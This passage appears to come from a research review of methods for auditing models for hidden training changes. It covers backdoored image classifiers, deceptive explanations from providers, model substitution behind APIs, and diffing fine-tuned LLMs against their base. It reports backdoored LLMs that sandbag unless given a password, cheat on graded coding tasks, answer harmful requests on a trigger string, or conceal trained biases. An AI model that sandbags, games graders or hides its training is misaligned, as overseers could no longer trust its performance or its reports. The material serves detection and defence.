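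For each method, a separate group of 100 people looked at the resulting pictures and tried to choose the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and even the best methods averaged below 50%. None succeeded on the style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best average, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

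The result was below 50%, but the task is much closer to an auditor's real position than drawing a box around a trigger in a picture that contains it. It is still easier than a real audit in one respect, because an auditor would have no list of eight options. The pictures could also serve as probe inputs for comparing a model with reference models, like the inverted images in Berta and colleagues' mystery-shopping study. Nobody would then have to recognise what the pictures show.

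### Spurious cues that nobody told the auditor about

Denain and Steinhardt's result for spurious cues was encouraging, because Integrated Gradients detected every affected network from ordinary images. A study published the same year reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, consider an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. The network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, and the engineer doesn't know this. (Some of the same researchers wrote the 2018 study that randomized networks' weights.)

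They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as spurious if more than 85% of these images moved to the cued class, and as normal if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% moved.

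They compared the two kinds of network on images without the cue, to imitate an auditor who does not know it. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how alike the attribution maps looked. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. These are the results for the tag.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
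| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Dog breeds | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning of an unknown cue. It is hard to reach this conclusion from the table alone. By their own rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so most of these maps look quite different. But the table doesn't show how similar the maps of two normal networks are. The spurious network's score of 0.35 with Integrated Gradients would be very unusual if two normal networks scored 0.70, but not if they also scored 0.35. The anomaly score includes this comparison, which may partly explain why Denain and Steinhardt found a difference, though they also used a different cue, training data and distance measure.

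When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the similarity between the spurious and normal networks' Integrated Gradients maps rose from 0.35 to 0.53, which seems to contradict the localization test. A normal network's map often highlighted the tag too, even though the network did not rely on it, so someone looking at the map could wrongly conclude that the network was using the tag.

A comparison with references may still work despite this problem. If the distance between two maps is one minus their SSIM, the distance between the spurious and normal networks falls from 0.65 without the tag to 0.47 with it. The average distance between two normal networks might fall further, for example from 0.60 to 0.30 (invented figures), because the tag gives all their maps the same bright patch. The suspect's anomaly score would then rise from about 1.1 to about 1.6, even though the maps had become more alike.

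Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers for spurious classifiers.

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about cues | Participants told about cues |
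|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects a classifier's prediction. Only people who saw TCAV results and knew about possible cues clearly rejected the spurious classifiers. Explanations made people who had not been told about cues somewhat more cautious, but their median answer was still undecided. The experiment tested human judgement, and participants had no reference models to show them what normal explanations look like.

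#### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, 2022) tested whether a machine could recognise networks that rely on spurious cues, using explanations that people find uninformative. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained a separate classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested whether it could classify the other 30 of each kind from one explanation at a time.

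The hardest images lacked the cue and belonged to classes it had never accompanied. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy on these images was 59% to 69% on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and 98% to 100% on 3dshapes, a set of simple three-dimensional scenes. Guessing would give 50%. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the cue in the 3dshapes maps. The maps from spurious and clean networks had an SSIM of 0.81 to 0.85 on images without the cue, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high similarity.

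Cardozo and colleagues also tested hypothetical explanation methods of known quality. Ideal heat maps, which pointed to the cue exactly when they should, gave an SSIM of 0.991 between the two kinds of network on images without the cue, while maps of pure noise gave 0.996. This similarity measure barely distinguished perfect explanations from useless ones, whereas the trained classifier was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise.

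An ordinary auditor could not use this method as is, because it requires many examples of networks with the modification. Each classifier also had to recognise only the kind of cue it had been trained on, and the images were far simpler than photographs. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can contain evidence of a modification that a general measure of visual similarity misses.

### How much the failures show

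Denain and Steinhardt consider failed detections more informative than successful ones because their reference models varied so little. If a modified model's explanation looked normal even against such similar references, it would probably also look normal against the more varied references in a real audit.

This argument is good for the particular audit they ran, but weaker for the explanation methods. Whether the audit flags a modification also depends on the choice of images, the distance measure between pictures, the averaging and the threshold, and a failure at any of these steps counts as a failure of the explanation. Cardozo and colleagues' results suggest that the distance measure may be at fault in some cases, and random images seldom include a missing class. The failures therefore show that an auditor should not rely on this combination of steps to detect blurred faces or missing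 classes, but they don't show whether a better combination would work.

The studies also differ in what a method has to do to succeed, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | What counts as success | Do the images contain the trigger or cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Steinhardt, detection | The suspect's explanations are more unusual than any reference's | Not deliberately |
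| Denain and Steinhardt, localization | Affected images score higher than ordinary ones | Half of them, for backdoors |
| Lin and colleagues | The highlighted region matches the trigger's position | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues, attribution | The map correlates with the trigger's position | Yes |
| Adebayo and colleagues, unknown cue | Maps from spurious and normal networks look different | No |
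| Cardozo and colleagues | A trained classifier identifies spurious networks | Some do, with separate results for each kind |

Only the detection test matches the situation of an auditor who has clean references and ordinary images but no examples of the modification. It used one architecture and one kind of task. The 2020 results varied considerably between architectures, so the ranking of explanation methods on ResNet-50 may not hold for other networks. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), attribution may not suit some tasks. In object detection, for example, triggers usually cause no clear anomaly in the attributions.

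Planted backdoors may also be easier to find than accidental faults because, as Casper and colleagues point out, planting one tends to create an especially strong link between the trigger and the answer. An audit that finds six planted backdoors might still miss a weaker shortcut that a network picked up from its data. But an attacker who knows the method can make a backdoor harder to find than those planted for the tests, so the tests do not give a reliable upper or lower limit on real performance.

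Using the audit on another kind of model should therefore begin with a new counteraudit on models of that kind, with enough examples of each modification. If the audit catches all of 14 independently trained models with one kind of backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of such models. If it misses one, the tester needs 22 models in total for the same confidence. Six models are too few to show that a method is reliable, although they are enough to reveal one that rarely works.

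## When the provider supplies the explanations

Auditors often can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. Without the weights, they cannot compute the gradients or activations that Integrated Gradients and Caricatures require. They can still use SHAP and LIME, which require only the model's answers. The provider may also return an explanation with each answer, such as the factors that led a bank to refuse a loan.

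A provider may have reasons to supply false explanations of its model's decisions. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, give the example of an insurer that illegally uses health information and leaves it out of its explanations. A company might also distort its explanations to stop competitors from reconstructing its model. An auditor who uses supplied explanations to look for hidden training changes therefore has to check whether the explanations are true.

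### Comparing the explanations with those of approximate models

Schneider and colleagues developed a test for an auditor who has a set of inputs and the provider's decision and explanation for each one. It works as follows:

1. The auditor trains several models to imitate the provider's decisions. Each learns from a random share of the data, between a third and all of it, and has an architecture that the provider might plausibly have used.
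2. For every input, the auditor computes each approximate model's explanation of the provider's decision, using the method that the provider claims to use.
3. They average these explanations and measure each approximate model's mean squared difference from the average.
4. They measure the same difference for the provider's explanations. If it is an outlier, the explanations are suspicious.

Unlike the reference models in the other audits, the approximate models are not known to be clean. If the provider's model approves every loan application that contains a certain phrase, and the data include such applications, the approximate models may learn to do the same. Passing the audit suggests that the explanations fit the decisions, but the model could still have a backdoor.

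Schneider and colleagues tested the method on networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative (87% accuracy) and sorted scientific abstracts into seven fields (75% accuracy). They used Grad-CAM to give each word a relevance score, then falsified the scores in two ways. Omission set the scores of chosen words to zero, as a provider might do with words that reveal gender. Noise multiplied each score by a random number between 1 − k and 1 + k. The auditor had 35 approximate networks.

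On the film reviews, the test reliably detected even small omissions. It detected noise reliably in every network only when k was at least about 0.8, meaning that scores could rise or fall by up to 80%. On the abstracts, the noise had to be somewhat greater. An alternative test, which checked how well a classifier could predict the decisions from the explanations, was much worse at detecting omissions.

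These results may depend on an error in the paper's formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the number of models outside the square root. With 35 models, this makes the standard deviation about six times too small. If the experiments used the formula as printed and honest scores follow a bell curve, a p-value cut-off of 0.05 would flag about 78% of honest providers. Ranking the provider's score among the other 35 would avoid the formula and give a false alarm rate of 1/36, or 2.8%, if an honest provider's model is exchangeable with the approximate ones.

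Schneider and colleagues also trained detectors on explanations labelled as truthful or deceptive. Accuracy rarely exceeded 60% for very slight deception, where guessing would give 50%, but it exceeded 90% for stronger deception. People found deception harder to notice. In a study with usable data from 140 participants, each person saw 25 film reviews with either the classifier's real verdict or the opposite one, and an explanation supporting the verdict shown. Participants rated their agreement that the verdict was correct on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.74 for real verdicts and 3.58 for reversed ones.

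#### Why approximation error limits the test

Let a be a word's true relevance in the provider's model and m its average relevance in the approximate models. With noise of strength k, the expected squared difference between the provider's explanation and the average is

(a − m)² + a²k²/3

The first term is present even if the provider is honest, because the approximate models do not work exactly like the provider's. If a is 1 and m is 0.5, the first term equals 0.25. Noise with k = 0.8 adds 0.21, which nearly doubles the difference, but noise with k = 0.2 adds only 0.013, which ordinary variation between models could easily hide.

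Omitting a word changes its squared difference from (a − m)² to m². If the approximation is good, omitting one word with relevance 2 adds 4 to the total, while omitting two words with relevance 1 adds only 2. Omitting a few important words is therefore easier to detect than omitting many minor ones.

Collecting more decisions does not remove the problem, because models that make the same decisions can rely on different features. Suppose a lender's model uses gender, which is closely correlated with occupation in the data. The approximate models might reproduce its decisions by using occupation. A lender who truthfully reported gender would then look suspicious, while one who falsely reported occupation would look honest.

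Detection was easier when the approximate models differed only in their training data than when their architectures and settings differed too. But an auditor can justify using models this similar only if they know roughly how the provider built its own. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself.

They also prove that some lies are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. A provider could reverse every decision of a two-class model and supply explanations to match. Its responses would be identical to those of an honest provider whose model had learned from reversed labels. Other lies are easy to expose. If a provider claims that "he" and "she" never affect its decisions, the auditor can submit two job applications that differ only in that word. Different decisions would contradict the claim, so the auditor would not need approximate models.

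### Checking whether the provider answers an audit differently

An auditor who does not trust the provider's explanations can compute their own with SHAP or LIME, but these explanations still depend on the provider's answers. Both methods send the model many altered copies of a record, some of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A dishonest provider might recognise these queries and answer them with a harmless model, while using a biased one for real applicants.

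Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, test for this by checking whether similar records get similar answers. Their detector, KNN-CAD, needs a collection of realistic records and the provider's answer to each. For a new query, it finds the 15 most similar records. It then takes the distance to the farthest of these with the same answer as the query, d_same, and to the farthest with a different answer, d_other. The query's score is

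d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If d_same is 1 and d_other is 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the answer is unusual for that kind of record. If all 15 neighbours have the same answer as the query, the score is 1.

The auditor scores a set of ordinary records and the queries generated by SHAP or LIME, then compares the two distributions. The measure is essentially the average score of the ordinary records minus that of the generated queries. A large positive value suggests that the provider treats the generated queries differently.

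Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on data about reoffending, credit and local crime rates. The deceptive systems based their real decisions on race or gender and hid this from the explainer. The researchers tried two versions of the deception on two of the datasets.

| Data | LIME, honest | LIME, deceptive | SHAP, honest | SHAP, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
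| Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Local crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the honest systems from the deceptive ones. With LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, and repeated runs varied by about 0.01 to 0.02. LIME generates less realistic queries, so even an honest model's answers to them look more unusual.

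There were no false alarms, but each explainer was tested on only three honest systems, and Carmichael and Scheirer used those same cases to find thresholds that worked. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms in three tests would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 63%. The systems also used very simple rules, such as predicting a high risk of reoffending for every African American defendant. A model that combines many features might give neighbouring records different answers for legitimate reasons.

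The auditor can also use these scores to help correct an explanation, by replacing the generated queries that score low and computing the explanation again. On the reoffending data, this made race reappear among the most important features.

Carmichael and Scheirer's method does not need reference models, because the provider's answers to ordinary records show what is normal. Realistic records can be expensive to collect, and sending many odd queries may alert the provider. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider that deceives only occasionally.

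### Whether explanations reduce the number of queries

If the supplied explanations are true, they may let an auditor reach a conclusion with fewer queries. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study this in *XAudit*, where the auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as gender. A model is sensitive to gender if changing only the gender in some input changes the answer.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in gender. If the model's answer changes in 1% of all possible pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding such a pair. The number of queries that explanations save depends on the kind of explanation and model.

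A counterfactual explanation is the most similar input that would receive a different answer. For a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, one counterfactual is enough to reveal the ratio of the weights. A flat boundary separates the two answers, and the shortest route to it is at right angles, so the change from the original input to the counterfactual is proportional to the weights. If the weights for income, gender and savings are 3, 0 and 4, the counterfactual changes those features in the ratio 3 : 0 : 4, which shows that the classifier doesn't use gender.

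An anchor is a region around the input in which the model gives the same answer. In the worst case, anchors barely reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose a lender approves everyone above some income and accepts an applicant who earns 50,000. The anchor might be "all incomes above 50,000", which is correct but does not help to find the cut-off. Typical anchors are more useful. In an experiment with census data on income, Yadav and colleagues needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate a linear classifier's weights with anchors as without them.

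A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of tests on individual features. Its explanation is the path of tests that the input followed. If gender appears on the path, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the auditor changes a value to send the input down another branch. The table gives average results for some of the trees.

| Data and depth of tree | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
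|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 levels | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest cover, 15 levels | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used the feature in question, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor can find a feature that is present. To show that a tree never uses gender, the auditor would have to explore the whole tree, and in the worst case the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

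These savings depend on an honest provider. Yadav and colleagues say that if all the answers and explanations come from a different model, no auditor could detect it through queries. They suggest that the provider give the real model to a trusted third party. If the answers are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this uses queries. To check a counterfactual, the auditor submits it to confirm that the answer changes, then samples inputs closer to the original to see whether any of them also changes the answer.

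Checking an anchor can take more queries than it saves. Under the standard bound, it takes about 18,400 queries to estimate how often the model gives the same answer inside an anchor to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Random testing needed about 600 in the earlier example. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend auditing without anchors if the provider is likely to lie.

### Whether users get the audited model

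Even an honest audit is of little use if the provider later serves a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that a model sold as GPT-5 by one unofficial reseller gave answers statistically distinguishable from the official model's on two benchmarks. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that organisations record which model version answered each request and repeat the audit when the provider changes the model.

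For language models, the supplied explanation is often a written summary of the model's reasoning. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to favour secret sets of words in these summaries, so that an auditor can check which model wrote one. But if a separate system writes the answer, a genuine summary does not show where the answer came from.

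An auditor who has the audited model's weights can check the answers themselves. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to do this when a provider may be sending only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor sends 200 prompts and runs the claimed model on each returned text to measure how surprising its tokens (words or pieces of words) are. Each response receives the score

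z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprise of token t, measured as minus the logarithm of its probability, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise that the claimed model would produce at that point. A response from the claimed model should usually score near 0.

Honest providers use different settings, which can shift all the scores together. The auditor therefore adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the scores centre on zero, and then counts the responses that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that each exceeds in at most 5% of simulated audits, and uses the highest.

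On 26 services that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed responses from the claimed model with real responses from substitute models. When 10% of the responses came from substitutes, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

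The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With ordinary user settings, the method detected it 69% of the time when the responses came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests instead of 200. A backdoored copy of the audited model could be even harder to detect, since its responses to prompts without the trigger might be nearly identical. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing methods either miss derivatives of the claimed model or falsely accuse honest providers that change their settings.

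Without the weights, an auditor can still check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and compares the probabilities that the service reports for the next token. On 290 altered versions of five models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported these probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish retraining from a change of hardware, or show that the service was running the audited model when tracking began.

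The following table compares what an auditor can test with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing a feature changes the answer, whether the provider answers an explainer's queries unusually, and whether the service has changed since an earlier date | How the model reaches its answers, and whether it behaves differently on inputs the auditor has not tried |
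| Outputs and supplied explanations | Whether the explanations fit the decisions and, if they are true, whether the model uses a particular feature, sometimes with far fewer queries | Whether the explanations are true when several mechanisms could produce the same decisions |
| Full weights | Whether supplied explanations match recomputed ones, whether the model's explanations are unusual compared with those of clean references, and whether a service's text is typical of the model | Whether every user gets this model, especially if the substitute is a close relative |

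## Auditing a fine-tuned language model against its base

Retraining a pool of reference models is usually too expensive for large language models, so an auditor may instead compare the suspect model with the public base model that the provider fine-tuned. This is a form of model diffing, the comparison of two related models to find out what training changed.

Any fine-tuning changes a model, so the auditor has to separate the expected change from anything the provider did not disclose. Some methods score prompts or words to find those that the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. Others produce a written description of the change, which the auditor checks against the provider's account.

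### Training the base to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of the expected change by training the reference to imitate it. Their method works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. At the last token of each prompt, they record the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to.
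2. They fine-tune a clean public model, preferably the suspect's own base, until its residual stream is close to the suspect's on these prompts. If r_ℓ(x) and s_ℓ(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations in layer ℓ on prompt x, the training minimizes the average of Σ_ℓ ‖r_ℓ(x) − s_ℓ(x)‖².
3. They run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how far apart the activations still are. The score adds up, over all layers, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations.

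After this training, the reference should process ordinary prompts much as the suspect does, including any changes from honest fine-tuning. But a backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts, so the reference has no examples of it to learn from, and the two models should still differ when the trigger appears.

Since the auditor does not know the trigger, the method also has to respond to prompts that only resemble it. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user just mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups because they were close to a trigger. They used the same groups for every suspect model and expressed the scores in standard deviations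 above the average for harmless prompts.

| Suspect | Group of prompts | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with the Harry Potter backdoor | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.06 |
| The same model | Obsession with a fictional franchise | 2.74 |
| Gemma-2, trained to fail tests unless the prompt contains a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.74 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | Disclosure of automated grading criteria | 8.93 |
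| Qwen2.5-7B as released for chat | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B as released for chat | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.85 |

Neither Harry Potter group activates the backdoor, but an auditor who saw the topic near the top of the list could investigate it further. Prompts with the actual trigger scored above 200. The score of 2.74 is much weaker evidence than the score of 6.06. If the scores follow a bell curve, one or two of the 518 groups would score as high as 2.74 by chance, but a score of 6.06 would almost never occur.

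The Gemma-2 model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test. From the high score, an auditor can tell that fine-tuning strongly affected how the model handles multiple-choice questions, but not whether it made the model better or worse at them. A model trained to answer such questions better might get a similar score. The auditor would have to look at the answers to find out.

For the Chinese models, the base version was the reference and the chat version was the suspect. The same comparison for Llama 2, an American model, gave no peak on topics that are politically sensitive in China, so the peak for Qwen2.5 is probably not a general effect of training a model to chat. But Haselhorst and colleagues say that the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. The signal for DeepSeek was so weak that neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the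 top ten. If the reference had been trained to avoid the same topics, the comparison could have missed the behaviour completely.

#### What a clean model looks like

Some group of prompts always ranks first, even for a clean model. The researchers also ran the method on a model they had fine-tuned the same way but without a backdoor. The distances were smaller overall than for the four backdoored models they had trained themselves. The top four groups had nothing obvious in common, and their z-scores were about what one would expect from the highest of more than 500. When the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts, three of the four fell considerably. The fourth, in which users claim that another AI gave them a full answer, rose.

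An auditor should therefore repeat the matching and concentrate on groups that score high each time and share a theme. Even these groups may reflect a harmless quirk of the fine-tuning data. The z-score measures variation between prompts, so it cannot show how high the top group usually scores in an honest model. To measure this, the auditor could apply the method to several clean fine-tunes and rank the suspect's highest z-score among theirs. This would give the audit a known false alarm rate, but each clean fine-tune would need its own matched reference.

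#### Where the signal weakens

The method works best if the reference and the suspect model share a base. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 as the reference for Qwen2.5, z-scores for prompts containing the trigger dropped to about 3 or 4, from about 7–10. Those prompts still stood out, but the auditor needs the weaker signal from prompts near the trigger to find it, and that signal could become indistinguishable from noise.

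Some triggers have no neighbouring prompts, so trying related subjects won't lead an auditor to them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 2 that answer harmful requests when the prompt ends in a particular meaningless string. Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives still scored high, probably because the poisoning had affected how the models refuse. But two honestly trained chat models can also differ in how they refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell such differences from the effects of poisoning.

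All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger models. The method also examines only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a behaviour that the model starts to compute only after it begins writing its answer.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to detect a particular word, the weights that first process that word should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words.

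The method starts with ΔW, the difference between one of the suspect's weight matrices and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune of the same base. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the base model to find x(k), the typical input that the matrix receives when the model reads that token. The token's salience is the average of

‖ΔW x(k)‖

over the relevant matrices in a layer. A large value means that the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

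Raw salience is almost useless for finding a trigger, because some tokens get high values in every fine-tune of the same base. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78 between their salience values. The method therefore computes salience for pairs of clean fine-tunes too, and standardizes each token separately:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here σ(k) is the token's salience in the suspect, and μ(k) and s(k) are its mean and standard deviation across the clean pairs. Suppose "the" has a salience of 30 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 2, while "ledger" has a salience of 6, with a clean mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their z-scores are 0.5 and 6, so "ledger" ranks higher after standardization even though its raw salience is lower.

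Khilar tested the method on small models fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored models instead agree with the user when the prompt starts with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included similar phrases paired with correct answers, so that the method could not succeed by picking out any unusual opening. The method ranks tokens by their highest z-score in the first few layers and returns the top one.

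The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar also tried raw salience on three designs, where it found none of the triggers, while standardized salience found all three. The 14 models use only six trigger phrases and all have the same kind of backdoor, so they are not 14 independent tests of whether the method works on backdoors in general.

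#### When the training settings do not match

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar flags a suspect if its highest z-score exceeds the highest from clean models set aside for this purpose. The method at first also flagged two of six clean models. Both were trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weights had moved less than the references' weights, a difference that the clean pairs did not have.

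Rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, zero false alarms is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 39%. Rescaling corrects only for the size of the change, so an honest provider who used different data or trained only some of the layers could still produce an unusual pattern.

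This method examines weights instead of explanations, and it does not describe how the suspect processes any particular prompt. A high-ranking word is a lead for the auditor to test, and it may have little to do with how the backdoor works. When Khilar reset all the weights that the method examines to their base values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

The largest model in the experiments has half a billion parameters, and all the models learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another detector based on weights whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion. Reading triggers from weights may also become harder as models get larger.

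### Describing what the fine-tuning was about

An auditor who has a ranking of prompts or words still has to work out what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, try to identify what the fine-tuning was about using unrelated text. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. They average these differences across the texts for each of the first five token positions.

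The average difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations on unrelated text often reveals the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning changes more than how the model handles that subject. Minder and colleagues convert this difference into words in two ways. The first is to insert it into a prompt and record which tokens the model predicts. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the top tokens included "Culinary". The second, called steering, is to add a magnified copy of the difference to the model's activations while it writes. When steered this way and asked for a joke, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended taking more risk.

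Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5, which acted as an auditing agent and could also prompt both models. They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave harmful advice, six played a game that required hiding a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

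| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences therefore helped the agent much more than extra prompts did. Chat alone worked well on the word-hiding models, whose replies openly mentioned playing a game.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by activating the idea of baking all the time. To test this, they substituted the base model's values for the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting unrelated text.

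If so, the traces should fade when the training data are less uniform, and they did. Adding 4,000 pieces of unrelated text to 40,000 training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and training documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. In some cases the mixture made the models worse at learning the false facts, but the traces faded even when the models still learned those facts well. General chat training left little or no readable trace.

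### Counting the words that become more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for smaller changes that remain when the fine-tuning data are mixed. Their method compares the two models' logits for each possible next token. For a piece of text x and a token v, the change is

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after some unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The model will still almost never write the word there, so an auditor who reads its answers will not notice the change. But its logit rises by about 4.6 if the other logits stay the same, which may be one of the largest logit changes in the vocabulary.

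Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 pieces of text. At each of the 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the fine-tuned one. It then counts how often each token appears in the lists and shows the auditor the most frequent ones. The method requires only the logits, but both models have to divide text into the same tokens.

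They compared the two approaches using Minder and colleagues' agent and grading method, on models trained with different amounts of unrelated text, up to twice as much as the fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and the agent got better grades when it used those tokens.

A model may have learned several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same places. They applied it to a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code. One group contained English and Chinese words for baking, and another contained words about code. A third consisted mostly of fragments in capital letters, apparently because the training documents had headings in capitals. This third group reflects a real effect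 of the training, but not one an auditor would care about.

They also tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its training first taught it false claims about what reward models (the systems that score answers during training) prefer, then taught it not to reveal them. One claim was that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. The list of tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another bias). The list also depended on the text used. With Spanish text, it included words for colours, which matched a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish.

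Finding a word related to a bias is much easier than finding the bias. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them. For example, they matched the token "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor who saw only "math" would have little reason to suspect that bias. They would have to ask the model many questions about mathematics and notice the reassurance.

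Neither this method nor Minder and colleagues' activation differences shows whether a change is abnormal. For example, a medical assistant with no hidden training changes would still produce a list of medical words. The auditor has to look for words that the provider's description of the training does not explain, or compare the list with lists from clean fine-tunes for the same purpose.

### Comparing only the answers

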